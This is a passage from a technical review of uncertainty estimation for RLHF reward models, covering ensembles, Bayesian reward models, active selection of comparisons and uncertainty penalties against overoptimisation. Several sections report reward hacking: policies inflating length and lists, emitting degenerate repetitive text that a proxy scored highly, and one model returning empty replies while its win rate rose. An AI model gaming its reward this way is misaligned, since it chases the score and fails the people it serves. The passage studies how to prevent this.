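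The study started with models from two families. The first was Qwen 3, a family of general-purpose language models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The second was the Skywork reward models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which are Qwen 3 models that Skywork's developers had already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The adapters and dropout needed so much computation that the researchers tested them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

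The linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better starting from a Skywork model than from a general-purpose one. With a general-purpose model, they fell behind the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the language model itself. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, so the researchers conclude that much of it could have done better with a different starting model.

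This fits the example of the merged features. Training on millions of comparisons pushes a language model to distinguish genuine sources from invented ones, if people care about the difference. But the linear head's uncertainty reflects only the new comparisons, so it doesn't account for anything the Skywork models got wrong in their own training.

Larger models ranked more pairs correctly, but the gains in ranking score shrank with size. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence in larger models, because the share of confident correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident mistakes fell. Above 4 billion parameters, the evidence comes only from the two methods with a frozen language model. Most of the small models' predictions were close to 50%, and the few confident ones were slightly too confident.

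Calibration was reasonable overall, with a calibration error generally below 0.10 and an error of the bounds below 0.04. However, the bounds from the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model were much less reliable, perhaps because the heads overfitted.

*RewardUQ* deliberately did not optimise any policy against these estimates, so a low rate of confident mistakes on RewardBench may rise once optimisation pushes a policy towards such mistakes.

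### Mistakes that all members share

Earlier work gives reason for concern. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to judge summaries. All members started from the same language model, but each had a new, randomly initialized final layer and trained on a different random half of the data in the first pass. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated.

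To test whether an ensemble's disagreement tracked its error, the researchers needed to know the true probability of each choice. They trained one model on all the human comparisons, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. The correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a model's epistemic uncertainty is useful. The predictions can be right on average while the disagreement is small on many of the pairs the ensemble gets wrong.

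Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from a single language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by training five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then made five reward models from each one. For a given size and task, all 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for a chat assistant.

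The reward models also scored each other's top-scoring answers. Each model's top answers got higher scores from models with the same pretraining than from models with different pretraining. Using larger models did not close this gap. An ensemble whose members share their pretraining therefore underestimates the uncertainty about a top-scoring answer, which is the one optimisation will select.

In both *RewardUQ* ensembles, the members share their pretraining. Adding members does not correct the errors they have in common. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that averaging can remove only independent errors. Pretraining several language models gives more varied members, but most developers cannot afford it at current model sizes.

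### Two reward models with a Bayesian design

The methods in *RewardUQ* add uncertainty to a fairly standard reward model. Two other 2026 projects instead change what the reward model learns. Both use variational inference, which trains a network to output the parameters of a simple distribution that approximates the posterior.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model that reads a set of example comparisons before it judges a new pair. It can therefore adapt to a different standard without retraining. For each answer it outputs a utility and a confidence score. The gap between the utilities gives μ, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A, by the usual Bradley–Terry formula. The two confidence scores add up to a concentration τ (unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty), and together μ and τ define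 a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities. Its standard deviation is

√(μ(1 − μ) / (τ + 1)).

If μ is 80%, a τ of 4 gives a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, and a τ of 99 gives 4 points. The model can thus distinguish a weakly supported estimate of 80% from a well-supported one.

Training rewards the model for predicting the recorded choice and penalises it for moving away from a uniform distribution. The penalty has a weight of λ/N, where N is the number of examples. Hong and colleagues proved that, for a single pair, the loss is lowest when τ = 2 + N/λ. With their chosen λ of 0.1, the best τ is 12 for one example and 162 for sixteen. The best μ rises from 92% to 99.4% but never reaches 100%, which limits how extreme the rewards become. However, the best τ depends only on the number of examples, so sixteen examples about cooking would justify as much confidence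 on a legal question as sixteen legal examples would. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect lower confidence on unfamiliar questions.

On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A conventional reward model reached 70.2% without any examples, so the main benefit of examples is that they can change the model's standards. Hong and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels on a share of the examples and checking whether the model reversed a matching share of its choices. In one test with 32 examples, the average mismatch was 10 percentage points, compared with 25 when they trained the model without the penalty. This flexibility is also a risk. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model matched that preference with up to 89% accuracy.

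*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, the tendency of reward models to favour superficial qualities such as length. Its model describes each answer by a list of factors and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them, using the same weights for every answer. Neither the factors nor the weights can be negative, and the priors push most of them towards zero. A probability distribution over each answer's factors represents ambiguity in human preferences, and a distribution over the weights represents epistemic uncertainty.

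With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter language model, this design raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 68.8% to 74.2%. An ensemble of ordinary reward models reached 69.9%. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 83.6%. Duan and colleagues also tested pairs in which the worse answer was longer and better formatted. On these pairs, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12, although the training did not target length directly.

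These results show that the reward model is more accurate and less biased. They don't show whether its distributions widen on unfamiliar answers, or how much of the gain comes from the Bayesian treatment and how much from the sparse, non-negative factors. Duan and colleagues also trained a chatbot on the new rewards. Two experts compared its answers with the original chatbot's on 50 questions, without knowing which was which. On average they preferred the new chatbot's answer 51% of the time and the original's 31%. The original chatbot had received no further training, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the new reward model from that of more training.

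## Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers have used close to 100,000 human comparisons to train a language model to write good summaries. Gleave and Irving calculate that, at five minutes each, these would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Uncertainty estimates could lower the number by identifying which comparisons would be most informative for training a reward model. One research group reports that its method, which relies partly on such estimates, needs less than a tenth of the usual number of labels. Other groups found that choosing comparisons by uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random.

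### A tenfold saving with simulated raters

The large saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open language models. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, replaced the human raters. It scored two answers and picked one at random, with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model.

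The usual procedure, which the researchers call offline RLHF, collects all its labels on answers from the starting model. Their own method works in small steps. For each batch of 64 prompts, it does the following:

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Choose one pair out of the 120 possible pairs and ask the rater which answer is better.
3. Update the reward model with the 64 new labels.
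4. Update the policy using the new reward model, and go on to the next batch.

The method chooses the pair with an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input z and gives a different reward function for each value of z. Sampling z is like drawing a reward function from a posterior. Here the network has 100 small heads on top of one shared language model. Each head adds the outputs of two networks, one that learns from the labels and one that stays fixed at its random starting weights.

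The fixed networks make the heads' predictions differ where there is no evidence. In the following example, two heads score a familiar pair of answers and an unfamiliar pair. The labels imply a reward gap of 1 for the familiar pair, while the trained networks have learned nothing about the unfamiliar one.

| Pair | Head | Gap from fixed network | Gap from trained network | Total gap | Chance that A wins |
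| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Familiar | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Unfamiliar | 1 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | 23% |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 71% |

For each pair of the 16 answers, the system uses each of the 100 heads to predict the chance that the first answer beats the second. It then asks about the pair for which these predictions vary most across the heads. This variance is a proxy for information gain that takes less computation, and both are zero when all the heads predict the same probability.

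One prompt was to classify a remark about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which a rater could only choose between at random. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." For this illustration the researchers used untrained heads, whose disagreement could reflect only how differently the language model represented the two answers. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from showing raters two dissimilar answers, which would not require a posterior. The study did not test an algorithm that simply picks dissimilar answers.

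The policy update raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to p − ½, where p is the predicted chance that the answer beats the other one in its pair. If p is 0.7 for one answer, that answer gets a push of +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. Earlier online methods worked for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every push.

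To measure progress, they had the simulated rater compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method reached a win rate that offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 labels to match.

### What the thousandfold figure assumes

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected with their method would be worth a billion collected offline. They fitted the same formula to both sets of results:

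win rate after n labels = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b).

Here a is the number of labels at which the formula gives a 50% win rate, and b determines how quickly the win rate rises after that. Two methods have equal win rates when (n/a)^b is the same for both. The number of offline labels needed to match n efficient ones is therefore proportional to n^r, where r is the efficient method's b divided by the offline method's b. For the saving to grow from a factor of 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, r has to be about 2.2. If r were 1.7, the saving at a million labels would be a factor of about 150.

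The tenfold saving is a measurement, but the thousandfold saving is an extrapolation to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 training prompts in the experiment. The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps climbing towards 100%. In an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, however, the learning curves all appeared to level off, and the paper argues that a reward model of any fixed size must eventually stop improving.

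### How much of the saving comes from uncertainty

The tenfold figure compares offline RLHF with a method that differs from it in several ways. The study also includes an intermediate version, online RLHF. Like the full method, online RLHF samples 16 answers from the current policy and updates both the policy and the reward model after every batch, but it picks the two answers shown to the rater at random. Its reward model is also simpler, with a single head, though the researchers report that a larger head did not help. The gap between online RLHF and the full method is therefore the best measure of what uncertainty adds.

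Both versions did much better than offline RLHF, and Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and uncertainty each bring enormous gains. They show the separate gains only as curves and do not say how many labels each change saves by itself. The gain from online training also has more than one source. The online versions train the policy on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest among the 16, using extra prompts that no rater sees, while the offline version trains on random pairs.

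The earlier paper isolates the choice of questions better, because its language model never changes. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, trained only a reward model, on top of a frozen Gemini Nano, a small Google model. They sampled 100 answers to each prompt and compared four ways of choosing two of them for a simulated rater:

- Passive exploration takes two random answers, as most RLHF systems do.
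- Boltzmann exploration favours answers that a single reward model scores highly.
- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most across ten heads.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two heads at random and takes each one's favourite answer, drawing again if they agree.

They then used each reward model to pick the best of 100 answers to new prompts. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. It also beat Boltzmann exploration, the best method they tried that didn't estimate uncertainty. This result supports using uncertainty estimates more strongly than the 2026 comparison with offline RLHF does, although a simulated rater again gave all the labels.

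Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it asks too often about answers already known to be poor. IDRL was designed to fix this weakness of plain information gain. The 2026 method nevertheless chooses pairs by much the same rule as infomax. The rule may work better there because the policy improves along the way, so fewer of the 16 answers are poor.

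The 2024 paper also tested whether the heads' uncertainty was informative. The ten heads predicted the rater's choices on single comparisons about as well as one ordinary reward model, but they were much better at predicting several choices jointly. Only joint predictions can distinguish not knowing which reply is better from expecting people to choose at random. In the earlier example of two replies to a legal question, the posterior is split between two near-certain predictions. A single model that predicts 50% for each choice gives a 25% probability that two people both choose A. The posterior gives 49%, because both people will probably choose whichever reply is better.

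*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* replaces the heads with a Laplace approximation for the last layer of the reward model. The method draws a reward function from the posterior and selects the answer it scores highest. It compares that answer with either another strong answer or the one that makes the outcome most uncertain, and a parameter α sets the mix between these two options. The experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and another reward model in place of people.

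With 1,400 labels, accuracy on new comparisons was between 57.7% and 59.7% for the five values of α, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 labels, it was between 58.7% and 63.5%, compared with 54.9%. Accuracy was higher than with random pairs in both cases, but the first result averages three runs with 500 test questions each, and the second comes from a single run. Random pairs also appeared to do worse with more labels, which suggests the figures are noisy. The study did not test whether the better reward model led to a better policy.

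### Studies that found little or no benefit

Christiano and colleagues already chose comparisons by disagreement in the 2017 work that made reward learning from comparisons popular. They trained an ensemble and asked about the video clips on which its members' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and some tasks went better when they chose questions at random instead. Gleave and Irving count around three quarters of the tasks in the 2017 work as improved by active selection.

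Later results in simulated control are similarly mixed. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that asking about comparisons on which an ensemble disagreed helped a robot arm learn some tasks, such as opening a drawer, but made no difference in others. In *LEMUR* (2026), picking the most uncertain clips from a pool ten times as large as needed gave only a modest gain over picking clips at random. The amount of behaviour each question covered had a considerably larger effect.

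For language models, Gleave and Irving ran an early test on real human labels. They used a dataset of about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and revealed 4,096 labels to each method. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one the method scored as most informative. One method favored the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to 50%. Two others used an ensemble of 417-million-parameter reward models, one through Thompson sampling and the other by choosing the comparison on which the models' outputs varied most. None did significantly better than random choice.

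The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was weak and rose only slowly with ensemble size, from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspect a trade-off in which staying close to the pretrained model lets each member be fine-tuned with few labels but leaves the members too similar for their disagreement to indicate uncertainty.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection with newer models. They used an online version of DPO, in which the comparisons are between the current policy's own answers. Their selection rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's answers have the highest entropy, meaning the policy spreads its probability over many different answers. From those prompts, it then takes the pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward.

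They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using several AI judges in place of people. The table shows some of their results, each averaged over three runs. The win rate is against the same model before this training, and the last two columns show the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

| Task | Model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, active |
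| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 61% | 62% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 93% | 72% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

The two methods had similar win rates in many settings, and random selection was clearly ahead in several others. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of questions and updates, compared with 9 for random selection. The extra time matters a lot when an AI judge supplies labels at almost no cost. It would matter less with human labels, because it adds about three minutes on a graphics processor, and Gleave and Irving allow five minutes for one human comparison. Even then, active selection would be worthwhile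 only if it reduced the number of labels needed, which it did not do here.

The last row of the table is the main evidence for active selection. With random pairs, Gemma-2B lost an average of almost 10 points on the benchmarks. The standard deviation was 16, about what one would expect if one run in three had collapsed and the others had been fine. Active selection avoided such collapses for this model on the harmlessness task, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it may reduce variance in fragile settings. Their other results limit even this claim. On general instructions with a weak judge, active selection was the method that collapsed for Llama-3.2-3B, and with the Skywork judge both methods lost more than 9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B.

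### Redundant and noisy questions

Selecting comparisons by uncertainty sometimes works no better than random selection, and one reason is that people's answers are noisy. People comparing language model answers typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, so a rule that looks for predictions near 50% will pick many pairs that people find equally good. Gleave and Irving think this is why that rule failed in their experiment.

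A question can also repeat one already in the batch. Developers collect labels hundreds at a time because updating a large model after every answer would be too slow. If the system scores each comparison separately, near-copies of the best question all get high scores. In the legal example, one answer provides 0.92 bits, and a second answer to the same question adds only 0.06. Scoring 320 copies separately would give a total of 294 bits, although together they can reveal at most 1 bit.

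Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, showed that this happens in practice. They used the same Reddit summaries as Gleave and Irving, a dataset with about 14,000 distinct posts and six to seven comparisons per post. They put an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model and chose batches of 320 comparisons by information gain. Only about 70% of the posts in a batch were distinct, and the reward model learned no faster than with random batches. Using larger language models, with 70 and 140 billion parameters, did not change this.

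Their remedy adds a second term to the score of each comparison:

score = information gain + β × (ln D − ψ(n + 1)).

D measures how far the prompt is from its neighbours in the language model's embedding space, so it is large for unusual prompts. n is the number of prompts already selected within that neighbourhood, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With the β of 0.01 that Melo and colleagues used, the first selected neighbour lowers a prompt's score by 0.01, and ten lower it by about 0.03 in total. The system updates n after every pick, so other prompts on the same topic quickly become less likely to be selected for the batch. Recomputing the information gain after each pick would take far more computation.

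With this term, nearly every batch contained only distinct posts until the supply ran low. The reward model needed 33% fewer labels to predict as well as it did with random selection on the Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data. Information gain alone also beat random selection on the news articles, though by less.

Melo and colleagues' method did worse when they removed the information gain and kept only the diversity term, so variety alone did not explain the improvement. It also did much worse when they replaced epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty, as one would expect if total uncertainty leads the method to ask about noisy pairs. The method still depends on the embeddings. If nonsensical prompts are scattered widely through the embedding space, the method will score them as new and valuable. The researchers measured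 how well the reward model predicted people's choices, but did not train a language model with it.

### Testing the explanations

The studies differ in several respects at once, so the table sets out those that might explain their results.

| Study | Source of uncertainty | Where the answers come from | Who picks the prompts | Better than random? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asghari and colleagues | 100 heads on one model | Current policy | Chance | Yes |
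| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 10 heads on one model | Frozen model | Chance | Yes |
| Gleave and Irving | Ensemble fine-tuned from one model | Fixed dataset | The method | No |
| Melo and colleagues, information gain only | Small networks on one model | Fixed dataset | The method | Only on news |
| Melo and colleagues, with diversity | Small networks on one model | Fixed dataset | The method, avoiding repeats | Yes |
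| Oh and colleagues | No posterior over rewards | Current policy | The method | No |

Shared pretraining cannot fully explain the null results, because the successful methods in the table also rely on a single pretrained model. The two DeepMind studies do use methods that keep their heads different. The 2026 heads contain fixed random networks, and a penalty ties the 2024 heads to their different starting weights. Gleave and Irving's members differed only in their random last layer and their share of the data. This may explain part of the difference in results, but Melo and colleagues got a gain from an ordinary ensemble once they stopped it from selecting redundant comparisons. Shared pretraining probably weakens the signal but doesn't eliminate it. None of these studies tested active selection with separately pretrained members, which would measure the effect directly.

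Redundancy is an explanation that better fits the results in the table. In the DeepMind studies, the system doesn't choose the prompts, only two answers to each, so it cannot fill a batch with near-copies of one question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in 2023, likewise calls diversity especially crucial when a system makes many queries. Gleave and Irving note that a fixed dataset like theirs may not contain the most informative comparisons, whereas a system that can generate 16 or 100 answers has more to choose from.

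Oh and colleagues have another explanation. They argue that a modern language model has already learned so much that any two of its answers make a useful comparison, so a selection rule can add little. But the online version of the 2026 DeepMind method also shows raters random pairs of answers from the current policy, and choosing pairs by variance still improved on it. The argument may hold, though, for the tasks Oh and colleagues studied, where they believe training mostly changes a model's style.

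The selection rule is the more likely cause of the null result. A policy has high entropy when a prompt allows many different answers, as a request for a poem does, so entropy is a poor measure of uncertainty about which answer people would prefer. The second stage then looks for pairs with a large implicit reward gap. At a gap of 3, the predicted probability that the higher-reward answer wins is already 95%, so the label can provide at most 0.29 bits of information. A Bayesian method would often avoid such a pair. The null result is good evidence against this rule, but weak evidence against choosing comparisons with a posterior over rewards, which the study did not try. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one form of active selection.

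Rules of this kind do sometimes work. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) compared several of them on mathematics problems. With one of their models, four rounds of training on random pairs raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, from 23.5% to 34.6%, while a rule combining entropy with the certainty of the preference reached 39.4%. On the harder MATH benchmark, the same rule had no advantage over random pairs after the first round (11.3% against 11.4%). Mathematical answers are right or wrong, so their labels may be less noisy than judgements of tone or helpfulness.

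A large gap in quality between two answers can also help train a policy directly, even when the reward model learns little from the label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used an epistemic neural network to choose which answers to compare from 30 language models. Its best rules favoured pairs in which one answer might be much better than the other. One of these rules, a reversal of double Thompson sampling, draws two reward functions and pairs the answer that scores highest under one with the answer that scores lowest under the other. The resulting datasets trained policies as well as or better than those from standard methods, with as little as one sixth of the labels. Large gaps are easy to find among answers from 30 models. Several answers from one small policy may all be about equally good, so Oh and colleagues had fewer large gaps to choose from when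 they applied the same preference.

The source of the labels may matter as much as any of this. In both DeepMind studies, the labels come from a single reward function with Bradley–Terry noise, as their reward models assume. The noise is not unrealistically low, since the simulated rater in the 2024 study gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time. But real raters also differ systematically from one another, and Zhou and Biyik found no benefit from choosing the questions when they used real people's answers about robot behaviour.

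The 2026 study also uses its simulated rater to determine win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit the rater's flaws would appear to improve. Oh and colleagues recorded an extreme case with the Beaver judge, a reward model trained for safety. During training, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from about 206 characters until the model returned an empty reply to all 16 prompts they checked, yet its win rate was above 70%.

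Melo and colleagues measured the clearest gain on human labels. On the Reddit summaries, they needed a third fewer labels than with random selection, so each chosen comparison was worth about one and a half random ones. On the news articles, each was worth about three.

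## Penalising answers whose reward is uncertain

However carefully developers choose their comparisons, the optimiser's curse draws a policy towards answers unlike any that people have judged. Pessimism guards against this once the labels are in, by judging each answer by a low plausible value of its reward. Usually this is

pessimistic reward = estimated reward − k × uncertainty,

where k sets the strength of the penalty. The uncertainty may be a standard deviation or a variance, and it may come from an ensemble or from a posterior over a network's weights. One recent method replaces it with a measure of how unusual the answer looks.

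### Subtracting the variance or taking the lowest score

In the following example, five reward models score two answers. The last column subtracts half the variance of the scores from their mean.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean − ½ variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The fifth model badly overrates B. Averaging reduces the effect of that error, but B still comes out ahead. Both pessimistic rules choose A.

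A KL penalty would not help here if the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, because the penalty does not depend on the evidence behind a score. Eisenstein and colleagues add that developers want the policy to move away from the starting policy when they can be confident an answer is better. A KL penalty holds back well-supported improvements as well as unsupported ones.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty from one formula. Suppose an adversary can replace the distribution of an answer's reward with a worse one, but pays τ times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

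pessimistic reward = −τ ln E[exp(−reward / τ)].

When τ is very large, the penalty outweighs the benefit of any change the adversary could make, so the formula gives the mean. As τ approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the reward has a normal distribution, the formula gives the mean minus variance/(2τ). The next table applies the formula to an ensemble in which eight members score an answer 2 and two score it −2, so the mean is 1.2.

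| τ | Full formula | Mean − variance/(2τ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.20 |

In the last row, the variance penalty puts the reward far below −2, although no member scored the answer that low. A normal distribution poorly describes these scores, since eight are high and two are low.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, which leaves no separate constant to tune. With normally distributed rewards, uncertainty then multiplies an answer's weight in the best policy by exp(−½(σ/τ)²), where σ is the standard deviation of its reward. If σ equals τ, the answer keeps 61% of its weight, and if σ is four times τ, it keeps 0.03%. This choice relies on an accurate σ, which small ensembles estimate poorly. With five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true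 value. Reducing that error to 20% would take 51 members.

Bayes' rule alone does not require subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues show that a common Bayesian reading of RLHF, which averages exp(reward/τ) over the posterior, scores an answer by its mean reward *plus* variance/(2τ), so uncertainty makes the answer more attractive. The argument for subtracting is that the posterior may be wrong, and optimisation will find answers whose reward it overestimates.

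### Early results with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by adapting Gao's gold reward experiment to open models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree at least that often. They then trained five proxies, each with 44 million parameters, on the same data with different random seeds.

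With best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation, with or without flipped labels. The plain average did overoptimise when a quarter of the labels were flipped. The ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a KL penalty of 0.01, which did not notably reduce performance. With a single proxy, a penalty of 0.2 was needed to prevent overoptimisation, and it significantly lowered the final gold score.

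Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed about the policy's answers during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the average score, but only about 20% when the variance was penalised. The unpenalised policy was therefore moving towards answers that some proxies overrated. Ensembles of four or five did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a wide range of penalty strengths worked.

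The researchers flipped randomly chosen labels, so the errors didn't favour any particular kind of answer. People's mistakes can be systematic, for example favouring longer answers, and this experiment didn't test how well an ensemble works when they are.

### A posterior over adapter weights

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) obtained the uncertainty from one reward model instead of several. They trained a 70-million-parameter model with low-rank adapters and applied a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. The variance of an answer's reward has the same form as for a Bayesian linear head, except that a list of the rates at which the reward changes with each adapter weight replaces the embedding. The variance is high if the reward depends on combinations of weights that the comparisons left undetermined.

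They give an example of what such a penalty has to prevent. After long training against an unpenalised proxy, a language model had to name a company that gives back to the community. It produced a paragraph that degenerated into "ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance". The proxy scored this 7.1, but the gold model scored it −0.9.

In their main test, Yang and colleagues again used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the gold score of the selected answers eventually fell as N grew. Subtracting the uncertainty gave considerably better gold scores at large N. Subtracting the standard deviation worked about as well as subtracting the variance, though the variance may have been slightly better at small N.

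An ordinary ensemble also did much better than a single model, and an ensemble with a Laplace approximation for each member did better still. In the combined method, the penalty comes only from the members' Laplace variances and ignores how much their scores differ. The method also treats the members' errors as independent, so with five equally uncertain members, the variance of their average score is a fifth of one member's variance. If the members make the same mistakes, the ensemble will look far more certain than it should.

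### Errors that every member shares

Suppose people preferred the longer answer in most training comparisons, where answers ran to about 100 words. Five reward models all learn that each word adds about 0.01 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 across the models. In truth, words beyond the first hundred add nothing.

| Length of answer | True reward | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
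| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 words | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 400 words | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

The estimate for the long answer is too high by 3, or 15 standard deviations. The disagreement is the same fraction of the estimated reward for both answers, so it gives no sign that only one estimate is sound. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves the long answer ahead, 3.8 to 0.95. Reversing the order would take a penalty of more than 20 standard deviations, which would also rule out many good answers. Taking the lowest of the five scores fails for the same reason.

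Eisenstein and colleagues found errors of this kind with human preference data. They compared ensembles of five reward models that shared their pretraining with ensembles of five that were pretrained separately. When picking the best of 64 summaries, policies using a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average made little difference overall, though it did slightly better with smaller models on the summaries. Taking the lowest score was generally worse.

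The judge in those contests was a larger reward model trained on the same human data as the ensemble, so the two may have made similar errors. The researchers therefore added a second judge, PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the data. Its judgements also favoured ensembles, but they showed more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning than the first judge's did.

Policies trained on the averaged score of separately pretrained models still changed in ways that people had not asked for:

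- The share of a chat assistant's answers that contained lists rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the text they copied from the post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers, which avoids errors by leaving out detail.

Policies trained on single members drifted in the same directions. The overlap was incomplete for lists, since only three of the five members led to a share near 50%, so a pessimistic rule might have caught some of that drift. The members disagreed much less about length and numbers, leaving such a rule less to penalise.

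Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that an ensemble's members tend to disagree about pairs that are hard to rank, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data. Their disagreement is therefore a less reliable measure of uncertainty there. The researchers suspect that dropout and epistemic neural networks have the same weakness, and suggest methods that explicitly account for distance from the training data, such as Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process.

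### A theorem about averaging

Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat each reward model in an ensemble as an independent draw from all the models a training procedure might produce. They prove that as the number of members n grows, a policy optimised for the ensemble's average reward approaches the policy that would be best for the average over all possible draws. The expected gap in true reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble halves the bound on this gap.

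The policy approaches the best one possible if the average over all draws equals the true reward. If the training procedure has a bias, such as the bonus for length, the policy instead approaches the one that is best for the biased reward. A reward model's average squared error is the square of this shared bias plus the variance between models, and disagreement between models measures only the variance.

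Even if the models are unbiased, the theorem doesn't establish how many are enough. In the worst case, the constant in front of 1/√n is exp(2R/τ)/τ, where R is the largest possible size of a reward. If R is 1, the constant is 7.4 when τ is 1 and about 5 billion when τ is 0.1. Real ensembles may converge much faster, but the paper includes no tests of them.

Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as a problem of decision-making under misspecification, which fits the length example. All five models assumed that reward rises linearly with length, and a posterior over the slope would have been just as confident. One response is to correct the bias, as Duan and colleagues try to do with their sparse reward model. Another is to penalise unusual answers, whether or not reward models disagree about them.

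### From curiosity to caution

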